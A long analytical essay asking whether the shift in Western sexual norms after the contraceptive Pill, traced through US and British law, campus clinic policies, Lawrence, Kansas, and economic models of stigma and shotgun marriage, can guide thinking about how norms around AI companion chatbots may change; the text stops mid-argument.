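# Sexual norms after the contraceptive Pill as a guide to how norms about AI companions may change

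## The question and the background it needs

Until the 1960s most Western societies accepted sex only between husband and wife. Many people broke this rule in secret, and an unmarried woman who became pregnant could lose her job, her family's support and her child. Within a generation the rule had lost most of its force. The contraceptive Pill, a hormone tablet that American regulators approved for birth control in 1960, came at the start of this change and features in many explanations of it.

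A few writers treat the change in sexual norms after the Pill as a possible guide to AI companions, meaning AI systems that people use as friends, confidants or lovers. The argument is that the Pill lowered the cost of sex outside marriage by making pregnancy unlikely, where "cost" includes risk, shame and lost prospects as well as money. Behaviour changed, and approval followed without any law requiring it. AI companions might follow the same path. They offer part of what a relationship gives with much less trouble, so more people will use them, and once enough people do, the others will stop objecting. The philosopher John Danaher raised this possibility for love and sex robots in *Uncoupling Cost and Benefit* (2023). In *Does Marriage Have a Future?*, the business scholar Debora Spar (2025) placed the Pill and "AI girlfriends" in the same series of technologies that separate things marriage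 used to combine.

### The marriage norm and the people who enforced it

The marriage norm is the rule that sex is acceptable only between spouses. Dubler (2006), in *Immoral Purposes*, traces it from Christian teaching, in which marriage turned lust into virtue, to American federal law. Two statutes, the Immigration Act of 1907 and the Mann Act of 1910, forbade bringing women across national or state borders for prostitution or other "immoral purposes". Judges had to decide which other purposes were immoral, and at first they judged sex by whether the partners were married. Dubler uses the term "marriage cure" for the result, which was that a wedding could make a couple's sexual relationship acceptable to the courts even though the two people and their conduct stayed the same.

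State law also gave marriage a "legal monopoly on sexual intimacy" as late as 1960, according to the legal scholar William Eskridge in *Marital Supremacy, Liberalization & Privilege* (2025). Almost every state treated sex between unmarried adults as a crime, called fornication, and many states and towns also banned unmarried couples from living together. Premarital sex accounted for 69% of all criminal cases in New Haven between 1710 and 1750, as the economists Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner report in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014). Sweeny's *Undead Statutes* traces how enforcement then dwindled until prosecutors virtually ignored the laws.

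By the middle of the twentieth century, most unmarried couples probably had less to fear from prosecutors than from people they knew. Parents taught their daughters to be ashamed of sex before marriage, partly because they cared about their daughters' prospects. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues stress that churches and states also had a financial motive to encourage this shame, because they paid to support children whose fathers did not. When an unmarried woman became pregnant anyway, churches, courts and parents pressed the couple to marry, and if that failed, they tried to make the father pay for the child.

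Employers and officials also imposed penalties. The historian Serena Mayeri, author of *Marital Privilege* (2025), found that American employers often fired unmarried women who became pregnant, and that these women lost cash assistance and housing, as Penn Today summarises her work. In the LPE Project's *Writing a History of Marital Privilege in an Age of Retrenchment*, Mayeri describes rules that categorically denied jobs, child custody and public housing to people who departed from the norm. Private landlords could turn an unmarried couple away, and Eskridge notes that housing discrimination laws often went unused on behalf of such households. Women needed a prescription for the Pill, so a doctor who disapproved of a woman's sex life could refuse to give her one.

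British evidence shows how these pressures affected individual women. A parliamentary committee heard from 142 people and organisations, around half of them mothers, about the adoption of unmarried women's babies between 1949 and 1976. The UK Parliament's *How women were persuaded to give up their children* reports that almost all of these mothers had kept the story secret for years, some for decades. The Church of England (2026), in a report on its own part in these adoptions, writes that typically a mother's family threatened to withdraw money and affection, the baby's father was absent, and the people responsible for her welfare pressed her to give the child up. The adoption body CoramBAAF wrote of "sometimes appalling treatment by professionals". No single enforcer had to be very harsh, because each one left the mother less able to manage without the others.

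The burden fell mainly on women, partly because a pregnancy was visible and a father could leave, and partly because women earned too little to raise a child alone. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that a working woman in France in the 1860s earned between 250 and 600 francs a year, about half a man's pay for similar work. Rent, clothing, laundry, heat and light took roughly 300 francs, and a wet nurse another 300, so even a woman earning 600 francs had nothing left for food if she kept a baby. The French Civil Code of 1804 had also barred the authorities from asking who the father was.

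Legislators often wrote the double standard into law. An English statute of 1610 sent a "lewd woman" to a house of correction for a year if her child was likely to need parish support. American seduction laws, which 37 of 48 states had by 1921, threatened the man with prison, but the New York model protected only a woman "of previous chaste character", as TIME recounts. In the period Mayeri studies, the American armed forces still dismissed servicewomen for pregnancy outside marriage while tolerating widespread extramarital sex and unplanned children among the men. Courts sometimes punished men too, as in 1601, when a Lancashire court had both parents of an illegitimate child whipped in public. Unlike a pregnant woman, though, a man could usually keep his part quiet.

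That difference matters because stigma, the shame and loss of standing that follow when others learn of a disapproved act, is strongest when the act is hard to conceal. The Pill lowered both the chance of having a child to raise and the chance that anyone would find out about the sex.

### What an AI companion is

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses as a friend, confidant, or romantic or sexual partner, even if it was not sold for that purpose. Danaher was writing about robots, but the companions now in wide use are mostly chatbots, programs that answer typed or spoken messages. Some companies sell chatbots as companions. Replika, launched in 2017, lets users name a character, design its appearance and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Character.AI offers conversations with characters that users can customise.

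Legislators have found it hard to define which chatbots count as AI companions. One bill before the US Congress covers only systems whose "primary purpose" is simulating friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic talk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026). Another defines them by what the software does, and covers a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". The purpose test would probably exclude ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells for general use, and that is a serious omission. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's legislative commission on technology (JCOTS) judged the distinction between companion products and other chatbots meaningless for policy. It cited, among other evidence, a British government finding that only 5% of people who use AI for emotional support use a product marketed for companionship.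 Defining AI companions by how people use them avoids excluding general-purpose chatbots that serve as companions.

People usually come to use a general chatbot as a companion gradually. Most participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had started with work or school assignments, planning, or looking things up. They slowly went from drafting emails and organising tasks to using the chatbot as a private place to work through distress, and most did not notice the change as it happened. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls this "relational drift". One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) began by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up using several chatbots as "extensions of their emotional workload". The drift can also reverse, as it did for others in the same study who used a chatbot intensively through a bad period and stopped afterwards.

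The technology makes this easy, even if nobody plans it. Developers first train a language model on a lot of text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its replies, so that replies people like become more frequent. People tend to like warmth and agreement. Many chatbots also store earlier conversations and draw on them later. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) calls the result "relational continuity", in which the user comes to regard past exchanges as part of an ongoing relationship. A tool for writing emails that has these features and is available at all hours offers most of what a product like Replika advertises.

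People use general-purpose chatbots and companion apps for overlapping purposes. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant and some used Replika as a writing assistant, and the paper concluded that companionship is a spectrum. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 46.8% of chatbot users who named a main use other than companionship still described the relationship in companionship terms. People may use words like "friend" loosely, so that figure is better evidence of a blurred boundary than of deep attachment.

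The unclear definition of an AI companion complicates the comparison with sexual norms. An unmarried couple in 1955 knew whether they had broken the marriage norm, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice every night may not know whether they have an AI companion, and the people who would disapprove may not know either.

### What a social norm is, and what moves when one changes

A social norm is a rule of conduct that people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential version of this idea, in which people prefer to conform only if they believe that others conform and that others think they should. Someone who loses either belief may no longer prefer to conform. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit and not a social norm, however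 common it is, because hardly anyone's brushing depends on whether others do it.

A legislature can repeal a fornication statute on a given day, but nobody enacted the marriage norm, so nobody could repeal it. The norm could end before the statute did or outlast it. The encyclopedia entry describes norms as the unplanned result of people's dealings with one another, and adds that researchers have a poor understanding of their sudden collapse. Smoking in public without asking permission, for example, went from normal to unacceptable in a short time, yet some norms that nearly everyone dislikes persist for generations.

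Part of the explanation is that three things can change separately: what people do, what they think others do, and what they themselves approve of.

Behaviour can change before approval does. According to figures from Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, about 40% of 19-year-old American women in 1968 had had premarital sex, while only 15% of women held a permissive view of it. (The second figure covers women of all ages, so part of the gap is between generations.) People's beliefs about what others approve of can change later still. In a small 1972 study, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If that guess was typical, unmarried couples faced a norm that the landlords enforcing it did not hold themselves. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. It can keep a norm in place after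 people stop supporting it, because each person who privately disagrees sees only that others conform.

The same distinction applies to AI companions. A survey that counts users measures behaviour, but not whether those users approve of what they are doing or have any idea how many others do it. If people use chatbots as companions and tell no one, behaviour can change a great deal while everyone's idea of what is normal stays the same.

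### Four conditions for the comparison

For the history of the Pill to be a guide to AI companions, four things have to be true.

1. The Pill caused a good part of the earlier change. Much else was happening in the same decades. Women stayed longer in education and took more paid work, churches lost members, and many countries legalised abortion. If those developments did the work and the Pill merely arrived at the same time, the episode is a poor example of a technology changing a norm.

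2. Law did not direct the change. Law was certainly involved: the US Supreme Court struck down restrictions on contraception in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) and *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), and state legislatures repealed fornication laws. The dispute is over what counts as direction. Letting people have a drug is a different thing from telling them to approve of what the drug makes possible. But a state that decides who may have the drug also has a say in whose behaviour changes first.

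3. The mechanism works without pregnancy. Pregnancy was the main risk of sex outside marriage, a large part of the reason for forbidding it, and the way other people found out. A chatbot cannot make anyone pregnant. Danaher lists costs of human intimacy that a machine might remove, among them betrayal, jealousy and emotional burden, but these are costs of having a human partner, and removing them does not obviously remove anyone's reason for disapproving of an artificial one. Something else would have to wear the disapproval down, such as the sight of other people doing the same thing, and it would have to be strong enough without help from a falling risk of pregnancy.

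4. There are signs of that mechanism at work with AI companions now. Rising use is too weak a sign, since people can do a thing in private for years and go on condemning it. Better signs would be users who tell their friends and lose little standing by it, people who revise upwards their guess of how many others have a companion, or approval that grows fastest among those who know a user. If disapproval hardened as use spread, that would count against the comparison.

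## Legal and medical records: how unmarried women got the Pill

For most of the 1960s, an American woman usually needed a husband or fiancé to get the Pill. Courts, doctors, university officials and state legislators gradually removed that requirement between 1965 and 1977. Few of them intended to change what people thought of sex before marriage.

### The Comstock laws and the women behind the Pill

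In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which classed contraceptives as obscene and outlawed mailing or importing them or printed information about them. According to *Access and Use of Contraception and Its Effects on Women's Outcomes* (Bailey and Lindo, 2017), forty-five states then passed or amended obscenity laws that mentioned contraception. The bans also kept doctors from learning about contraception. In one large survey, only 10% of physicians who had qualified before 1920 had learned anything about it at medical school.

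Margaret Sanger led the campaign against these laws. In 1936 a federal appeals court allowed a doctor to import contraceptives for her patients, and a year later the American Medical Association dropped its opposition to birth control. Bailey and Lindo report that 61% of Americans polled by Gallup in 1936 favoured the birth control movement, and that by 1959, 73% thought birth control information should be available to anyone who wanted it.

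In the early 1950s Sanger brought the biologist Gregory Pincus together with Katharine McCormick, a rich former campaigner for women's suffrage. McCormick and Planned Parenthood, which grew out of Sanger's work, paid for Pincus and the physician John Rock to develop a contraceptive pill. JURIST's *Legal History of Contraceptives* dates their first successful human trials to 1954.

The Pill was partly an activists' project, and its sponsors meant it to change women's lives by letting them decide for themselves when to have children. That is a different aim from making sex outside marriage respectable. The historian Beth Bailey writes in *Sex in the Heartland* (1999), as quoted by Notable Quotes, that the Pill's developers did not intend to promote what most Americans then called "promiscuity". The arguments that later won federal money for birth control were mainly about population growth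 and poor families having more children than they wanted.

### Why the prescription mattered

The Pill had been on sale since 1957 as a treatment for menstrual disorders. The economist Caitlin Myers (2021) writes in *Confidential and legal access to abortion and contraception, 1960-2019* that half a million women were taking it by the time the US Food and Drug Administration approved it as a contraceptive in June 1960. Some of them were presumably already using it to prevent pregnancy. By 1965, 6.5 million married women were on the Pill, but there are no figures for unmarried women in this period.

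State bans had done little to stop the sale of condoms, which gas stations and vending machines supplied illicitly. The Pill was easier to control because a woman needed both a doctor and a pharmacist to get it, and either could lose their licence for breaking state law. Martha Bailey argues in *More Power to the Pill* (2006) that this is why restrictions on the Pill were effective when those on other contraceptives often were not. Any doctor could also refuse to prescribe it.

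In most states that veto, not a statute, kept the Pill from unmarried adults. Myers reviewed state statutes, court rulings and opinions by attorneys general, and found only two states, Massachusetts and Wisconsin, whose contraception laws distinguished between married and unmarried people. Elsewhere the law was unclear for an unmarried woman of 21, and what she could get depended on whom she asked.

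### The courts: from couples to individuals

Connecticut had gone further than other states by banning the use of contraceptives as well as their distribution. The Supreme Court struck that law down in *Griswold v. Connecticut* in 1965. Justice William O. Douglas asked whether the police should search "the sacred precincts of marital bedrooms" for signs of contraceptives, as The Saturday Evening Post's *The 150-Year Battle Over Birth Control* (2023) recounts. The Court recognised this right for married couples, so the ruling loosened the law on contraception but left the marriage norm intact.

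Massachusetts legislators responded by rewriting their own ban to apply only to unmarried people. One of the two explicit marital conditions in American contraception law was therefore newer than the Pill.

The activist Bill Baird broke the Massachusetts law on purpose. At the end of a lecture at Boston University, he handed a young woman a package of contraceptive foam, a felony that carried up to five years in prison. Under the law, as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), married people could get contraceptives on prescription. Single people could not get them from anyone to prevent pregnancy, but anyone could get them to prevent disease.

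Massachusetts defended the law as a way to discourage premarital sex. Justice William Brennan did not believe this, because the law's exception for disease left contraceptives widely available to single people, and a married person could get them for use in an affair. He also thought the penalties made no sense, since fornication itself was a misdemeanour punishable by 90 days in jail. Brennan wrote that it would be "plainly unreasonable" to assume that the state had prescribed pregnancy "as punishment for fornication". In practice, though, the marriage norm had largely worked that way, with the risk of pregnancy deterring sex outside marriage.

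The Court ruled on grounds of equal treatment that unmarried people must have whatever right to contraceptives married people had. The ruling did not create a right to sex outside marriage or require any doctor to write a prescription. Wisconsin was still enforcing its own ban on sales to unmarried people in 1974, when a federal court struck that down too.

### Doctors who prescribed only to wives and fiancées

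The best count of medical practice comes from university clinics. Ralph Butterworth of Washington State University studied 315 of them, and a student newspaper printed the results in April 1967. Miller (2017), in *From the Archives*, a reprint of that article, gives the breakdown:

| Policy on the Pill | Share of campus clinics |
|---|---|
| Did not prescribe it | 55% |
| Married students only | 26% |
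| Single women who intended to marry | 8% |
| Medical purposes other than birth control only | 7% |
| Unmarried women | 4% |

Reason's *Geopolitics and the Pill*, a review of a book by the historian Elaine Tyler May, reports that 45% of colleges had health services that prescribed the Pill in 1967. That figure matches the sum of the table's four lower rows, but it makes access sound much wider than it was, because only about one clinic in 25 would prescribe birth control to a single woman with no plans to marry.

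Some women got round the rule by lying. *In 1965, Brown physician sparked furor over the Pill* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2007) reports that Toby Simon, who later ran health education at Brown University, got the Pill by wearing a toy ring from a Cracker Jack box and telling her doctor she was getting married. The head of student health at the University of Chicago, whom Myers quotes from a 1966 magazine article, knew that students used engagement rings this way. He said they also borrowed pills from each other or used a married sister's prescription, and that getting them was "not a very formidable task". He may have underestimated the difficulty, since he was describing the women who succeeded.

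Some doctors who enforced the rule did not seem to believe in it. John Lagen, who directed student health at the University of California's medical campus in San Francisco, refused to give any student, married or single, the Pill for birth control. He told Miller that "the world as a whole is not ready for it", but also that this attitude was left over from the Victorian period. He and his fellow directors wanted to avoid criticism from parents and citizens. This resembles the pluralistic ignorance of the landlords interviewed in 1972.

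In some places the practice continued after the 1960s. In 1970 the University of Minnesota's health service declined to renew a graduate student's prescription because she was single. Its director told the *Minnesota Daily* that the service was for those most in need of it, meaning women "married or about to be married". *The University of Toronto Health Service, Oral Contraception, and Student Demand* (Sethna, 2005) describes how Toronto changed a similar policy only after pressure from male and female students.

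### Lawrence, Kansas, 1966 to 1973

Beth Bailey's *Sex in the Heartland* follows the sexual revolution in Lawrence, a university town in Kansas. According to the historian Sharon Wood's review, Bailey argues that the sexual revolution brought access to the Pill, not the reverse. Local newspaper reports show the change almost year by year.

Kansas banned the sale of contraceptives until 1963, with no exception for doctors. The ban was gone by November 1966, when Raymond Schwegler, director of the University of Kansas clinic, told a student forum that his doctors prescribed the Pill only to married women. He said the clinic would "not contribute to the recreational activities of the campus". Hardesty, in *Birth control practices debated*, also reports that a minister on the panel thought the policy unfair unless the university was also prepared to expel students known to have had premarital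 sex. Schwegler evidently defended the policy despite knowing how common premarital sex was, since he replied, "We'd have trouble keeping the student population up."

Most doctors in the town had the same policy. One told the student reporters Phillips and Morgenthaler that she gave prescriptions to wives and to girls who could show that they were getting married. "But to unmarried women? Heavens no!" (*Pills hard to get in Lawrence*). A gynaecologist prescribed the Pill to widows and divorcees but seldom to single women, partly because he did not want a reputation for it. At the same university's medical centre in Kansas City, however, doctors usually prescribed it to women over 21 without asking whether the purpose was "moral or immoral". *The pill and how to get it*, by the same reporters, describes a student who got her pills there at 20. The doctor gave them to her without a prescription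 and warned her that they could both be in trouble if her parents found out.

Over the next three years, other people in Lawrence made the clinic's rule matter less. In the autumn term of 1967 a local physician, Alex Mitchell, attacked it at another panel, according to the University Daily Kansan's *Birth Control Panelist Calls KU Rule 'Idiotic'*. By 1969 Mitchell was seeing patients weekly at a Planned Parenthood clinic in town, and the county health department was providing the Pill to any woman over 18, free if she could not pay. About 300 women a month went to the health department for birth control, according to the Kansan's *The Pill 'available' to coeds here* (1969). The department's director guessed that half or more were students, most of them unmarried. Schwegler's clinic was still reluctant, but he said the controversy had died down once students learned they could get pills elsewhere.

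The clinic itself changed its policy in 1972. On 4 February about thirty women, who became known as the February Sisters, occupied a university building overnight with four of their children. Their demands included a day care centre, a women's studies department and a health programme with ready access to birth control. *Remembering KU's February Sisters* (Emily Taylor Center for Women & Gender Equity, 2024) recounts that university leaders agreed to support a women's health programme before the occupation ended, and that the clinic then began prescribing to unmarried students. The chancellor said that work on many of the demands had already begun, so the occupation may only have speeded things up. The occupation came seven weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Eisenstadt*. *Women Urged To Utilize Watkins* (Kendell, 1973) reports that by August 1973 county officials were urging students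 to get their pills on campus, because the health department had only one half-time physician and could not cope with the numbers.

The Lawrence reports fit Bailey's argument well for the early years. Students were having sex, and some were asking for the Pill, well before most local doctors would prescribe it. National figures also suggest a late start, with only 15% of unmarried women aged 15 to 19 using the Pill in 1971, according to the History News Network. But Bailey also writes that the Pill "to a great degree, made possible" the revolution among heterosexuals, which is a larger claim than Wood's summary suggests. Both statements can be true if single women's demand came first and the Pill then allowed many more of them to act on it.

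### Women under 21

In 1960 the age of majority, at which a person becomes a legal adult, was 21 in most states. A doctor needed valid consent to treat a patient, and a minor generally could not give it, so an unmarried 19-year-old student needed a parent's permission as well as a willing doctor. Marriage removed the requirement. Martha Bailey notes that pregnancy or motherhood also removed it in most states. A teenager who already had a baby could therefore ask for the Pill on her own.

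The Vietnam War did more than any argument about contraception to give women aged 18 to 20 the right to consent to a Pill prescription. The government could draft men at 18, but they could not vote until 21. The Twenty-Sixth Amendment lowered the voting age in 1971, and many state legislatures lowered the general age of majority at around the same time. This let women consent to medical treatment, including the Pill, at 18. Martha Bailey checked whether the states that moved early already differed from the others. She compared their 1960 figures for women's education, wages, family size, washing machine ownership and other characteristics, and only the Catholic share of the population clearly predicted the timing (states with more Catholics moved later). Among states that lowered the age of majority, those with higher casualty rates in Vietnam tended to do so sooner.

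Other women gained access through "mature minor" rules, under which a minor who understands a treatment can consent to it. In Kansas, the precedent was a 1970 case about a hospital that had treated a minor's injured finger without a parent's permission. In 1969, Illinois legislators allowed doctors to supply contraception to a minor who was married, pregnant or a parent, who had a parent's consent, who would otherwise face a serious health hazard, or who had a referral from a doctor, a clergyman or Planned Parenthood.

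In *Carey v. Population Services International* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on distributing contraceptives to anyone under 16. The ruling covered only nonprescription products, though Myers thinks its reasoning suggested the same rule for the Pill. By 1979, 29 states had laws or doctrines that let minors get contraception from any provider without telling a parent. States adopted these rules at different times, which later gave economists a natural experiment, but Myers found that four of the main papers disagreed about the date in 35 of 51 jurisdictions.

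### Britain and Ireland

In Britain, the National Health Service (Family Planning) Act of 1967 allowed local health authorities to give contraceptive advice and supplies regardless of marital status. It did not require them to, and provision varied from place to place. From 1974 the health service offered free contraception to everyone, married or not. Unmarried women in Britain did not need a court ruling to get the Pill, though they could still meet a disapproving doctor.

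Ireland kept the marriage condition for longer. A 1935 law banned the sale and import of contraceptives, but doctors could prescribe the Pill to regulate the menstrual cycle, and many women took it on that basis. In 1973 the Irish Supreme Court upheld a married woman's right to import contraceptives, reasoning from marital privacy as the American judges had in *Griswold*. The legislature responded with a 1979 act that allowed contraceptives on prescription for "bona fide" family planning, which people generally took to mean married couples. Irish law did not let all adults buy condoms without a prescription until 1985.

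### Three roles of law

Whether law directed the change depends on the law. Fornication statutes, which banned sex between unmarried people itself, clearly changed after behaviour did. Prosecutors had almost stopped enforcing them, but the Massachusetts penalty was still in force when *Eisenstadt* reached the Supreme Court. Probably few couples waited for repeal before having sex.

Courts lagged behind public opinion on contraception in general. Six years before *Griswold*, nearly three-quarters of Americans already wanted birth control information to be freely available. On contraception for single women, judges and legislators were probably ahead of opinion. Few American women held a permissive view of premarital sex in the late 1960s, yet in 1970 Congress passed Title X, which funded family planning clinics and required them to serve people regardless of age or marital status. But these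 decisions came after the change in behaviour, since premarital sex was already common among the young.

Most of the officials who widened access to the Pill were concerned with other issues. Members of Congress were worried about poverty and population growth, and state legislators about young men who were old enough to be sent to war but not to vote. These officials gave unmarried women access to the Pill without having to say whether unmarried women should be having sex. This probably made the change easier, because legislators could vote for it even if they disapproved of sex outside marriage.

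Starting with *Levy v. Louisiana* in 1968, the Supreme Court also struck down many of the rules that disadvantaged children born outside marriage. In *Gomez v. Perez* (1973), it held that a state that required fathers to support their legitimate children had to give illegitimate children the same right. The judges' main reason was that a child should not suffer for what its parents did. Someone could agree with that and still condemn the parents, so these rulings are weak evidence of whether the law was ahead of public opinion on sex. They also have no obvious counterpart for AI companions, because there is no child to support.

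The change was unregulated only in the sense that no court or legislature told Americans to approve of sex outside marriage. Officials and doctors still decided who could have the Pill and when, and for most of the 1960s they gave it mainly to married women, for whom sex was already accepted. ChatGPT and Replika reached the public without that kind of control, so single adults who wanted to use one as a companion did not have to pretend to be married, as some women had done to get the Pill.

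## Economic models: why safer sex could weaken the stigma

It is easy to see why more unmarried women had sex once they could avoid pregnancy, but harder to see why other people stopped minding. Economists have tried to explain both changes with mathematical models, in which imaginary people weigh benefits against drawbacks and the economist works out what happens when one of the drawbacks shrinks. Such a model can show that an explanation is coherent and roughly how large an effect it could produce, but not that events happened that way.

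### Shame as something parents pay for

In the model that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues published in 2014, people live through youth, adulthood and old age. A girl's only decision is whether to have sex before marriage. She does so if the pleasure is greater than the expected loss, which is the chance of pregnancy multiplied by what she would lose by having a baby. With a baby, she would earn less, probably marry a poorer man and feel ashamed, though less ashamed if many girls her age were having sex too. Boys make no decisions in the model, because a man could walk away from the child.

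Her parents have taught her to feel that shame, because they care about the household she will end up in. Economists call this teaching socialisation. Parents do it only until more of it would no longer be worth the time and effort.

A simple example shows how contraception changes that calculation. Suppose a birth would cost 100 units, and the parents' effort at socialisation lowers their daughter's chance of having sex by 10 percentage points. Without contraception, a sexually active woman has about an 85% chance of pregnancy within a year, so the effort saves 0.10 × 0.85 × 100 = 8.5 units. *The Wife's Protector* (Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky, 2019) assumes a 5% risk for some recent methods, including implants and injections. At that risk, the same effort saves only 0.5 units. If the effort costs the parents 2 units, they will make it in the first case but not in the second.

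The table's middle column shows the savings in the simple example. The right-hand column shows them adjusted for another feature of the published model.

| Yearly risk of pregnancy | Saving if the effort always cuts the chance of sex by 10 points | Saving if the daughter feels shame only after a birth |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.03 |

In the published model the shame comes with the birth and not with the sex. A girl who is unlikely to become pregnant is also unlikely to feel the shame, so the same teaching deters her less. The risk of pregnancy therefore counts twice, and the value of the parents' effort falls with the square of the risk. (The right-hand column assumes that the number of girls close to changing their minds stays the same.)

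Safer sex gives parents less reason to stigmatise it, but it may also bring more girls close to deciding in favour of it, which gives parents more reason to try to dissuade them. In the model, these two effects roughly cancel out until the 1980s, and then parental effort drops sharply. To someone observing the model's families, this would look like a sudden moral change, although the risk of pregnancy had been falling for eighty years.

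In the model, parents discourage premarital sex because a birth would have bad consequences, so they make less effort when a birth becomes unlikely. They do not need to decide that premarital sex is morally acceptable. Many real parents thought that sex before marriage was a sin whether or not it led to a child, and the model leaves that belief out.

Some evidence suggests that shame depends on what a girl has to lose. In a 2002 survey, 68% of teenage girls from the richest quarter of families said they would be very upset to become pregnant, compared with 46% from the poorest quarter. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also followed American schoolgirls between 1994 and 1996, and found that those who felt less shame about sex were more likely to start having it. Schoolmates' behaviour mattered too, but less. A typical difference in shame (one standard deviation) went with a 5.3-percentage-point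 difference in the chance of starting, compared with 2.5 points for a typical difference in how many schoolmates had already had sex.

This peer effect made little difference in the economists' model. By the end of the simulation, about 64% of girls have premarital sex with the effect included, compared with 61% without it. This suggests that seeing other people's behaviour may do little to weaken a norm unless the risk also falls. But the estimate of the peer effect comes from the 1990s, when most girls already had sex before marriage, so one more example probably made less difference than it would have in 1960.

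### Why approval arrives late

In the model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, approval of premarital sex lags some years behind practice. This is because they assume that the share of each generation who approve of it equals the share who had it when young, and that society's approval is the average across the three generations alive at the time. If 20% of grandmothers, 40% of mothers and 60% of daughters had sex before marriage, current practice is 60% but approval is only 40%.

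This lag arises because no woman in the model ever changes her mind, so approval rises only as older women die and younger ones replace them. In the surveys the model is meant to explain, the share of women with a permissive view tripled between 1968 and 1983, to 45%. That rise was probably too fast to come from generational replacement alone, so some women had presumably changed their minds.

In a 2008 draft, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argued that stigma falls later than the risk partly because parents pass it on to their children. The published paper illustrates this with an imaginary girl who grows up in a country with poor contraception and moves at about 15 to a country where it is good. She is more likely to have premarital sex than the girls she left behind, because the risk is now lower and more of her peers are doing it, but less likely than girls born in the new country,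 because she still feels the shame her parents taught her. A girl who grew up just before contraception improved would be in much the same position. The shame she learned when the risk was higher could last for the rest of her life.

In the model, the share of girls who have premarital sex starts at 26% and reaches 64% by the end of the century when parents relax their efforts to instil shame. If parents had kept up their effort of 1900 throughout, the share would still have reached 53%. Most of the rise therefore came directly from the lower risk, and the weakening of shame added the rest. The economists also point out that the sexual revolution was quick, which suggests that inherited stigma did not last long once the reason for it had gone.

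### Churches and states

The shame attached to sex outside marriage also had costs for people other than parents. Medieval English manors charged bondwomen who committed fornication a fine called the leyrwite, which was six pence, or about eight days' wages. In eighteenth-century Ireland, some parishes employed a "lifter", a woman who secretly collected abandoned babies and left them in the next parish, which then had to support them. One lifter moved 27 babies in a year, seven of whom died in her care.

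The published version of the model adds a church and state, treated as one body, that wants fewer births outside marriage. It can spend resources on making parents feel disgraced if an unmarried daughter has a child, and parents respond by putting more effort into socialisation. Each set of parents takes the behaviour of other people's daughters as given, but the church and state can change the behaviour of all the girls because it reaches every family. As contraception improves, it has less reason to spend resources on stigma, so it cuts back, and parents also put less effort into socialisation.

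Some churches relaxed their position at about the time this explanation predicts. In 1971 the German Protestant Church published a memorandum implying that couples who intended to marry could decide for themselves about premarital sex, and in 1987 the Episcopal Bishop of Newark called for the blessing of relationships outside marriage. The Catholic Church is a problem for the explanation because it went on opposing nearly all forms of contraception. An institution that cared only about limiting births outside marriage would have welcomed the Pill. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues accept that churches may have other ideals, and say they chose to model this aim because it is simple.

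They also ask why rules against premarital sex collapsed so fast when religious rules about food did not. They suggest that sexual desire gives people a strong reason to break the rules, and that better contraception let them do so in private.

### How well the model fits

Economists calibrate a model by adjusting values for things they cannot observe, such as how much parents dislike the effort of socialisation, until the model reproduces known figures. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose twelve values in this way to match nine figures from around 2000. Because the model had more adjustable values than figures to match, a close fit for that period is weak evidence for it. The economists also had no data for one input, the time mothers spend teaching daughters about sex, so they approximated it roughly by assuming it was proportional to all the time mothers spend on their children's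 education and play.

In a harder test, the economists set contraception back to its state in 1900, and the model only partly reproduced the past. In the model, 26% of girls have premarital sex in 1900 and 64% around 2000, while the actual figures by age 19 were 6% and 75%. Part of the second gap arises because the economists calibrated the model to a survey that gave 65%. Including the church and state lowers the model's figure for 1900 to 17%, still nearly three times the actual figure. Improved contraception therefore produces a large rise in premarital sex in the model, though a smaller one than actually took place.

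The timing fits less well, because the fastest change in attitudes came before the largest fall in the measured risk. The economists estimate that the average yearly risk of pregnancy was 72% in 1900, 54% in the late 1960s, 48% in the early 1980s and 28% in 2002. The risk fell only modestly between 1968 and 1983, while approval tripled. However, these averages leave out abortion, which became much easier to get in those years, so the risk of an unwanted birth fell by more than these averages show.

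The Pill accounts for only a small part of these figures. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe its effect on teenagers as "very marginal" because few of them took it. Greenwood and colleagues report that 4% of women who first had premarital sex in the early 1960s were on the Pill at the time, compared with 12% in the early 1970s. In both periods, condoms were more common than the Pill, and more than half of the women used no contraception. If the model is right, it supports the claim that contraception as a whole weakened the marriage norm, but it provides little evidence about what would have happened without the Pill.

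### Bargaining and the people who never used the technology

In the model of parents and daughters, a woman who does not use contraception faces the same risk as before. Akerlof, Yellen and Katz (1996), in *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing in the United States*, argue that the new technology still changed her position, because it changed what men could expect from other women.

The models start from the custom of shotgun marriage, in which a couple marries because the woman is pregnant. More than half of the unmarried American women aged 15 to 29 who were expecting a first child between 1930 and 1964 married before the birth. By the early 1990s, only 15% did. Hoffman gives these figures in *Abortion, Contraception, and Non-Marital Births* and also explains the bargaining step by step.

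A woman can refuse sex before marriage, agree to it if the man promises to marry her should she become pregnant, or agree without a promise. The man then accepts her terms or leaves to look for someone else. Suppose that for 80% of women a pregnancy would be a disaster, and that the other 20% want a child, preferably with a husband but without one if necessary. Before contraception and legal abortion, the first group insists on a promise. A man who refuses has only a one in five chance that the next woman he meets will be from the second group, so he makes the promise. Women in the second group can then get the promise too, because the first group has made it the usual condition.

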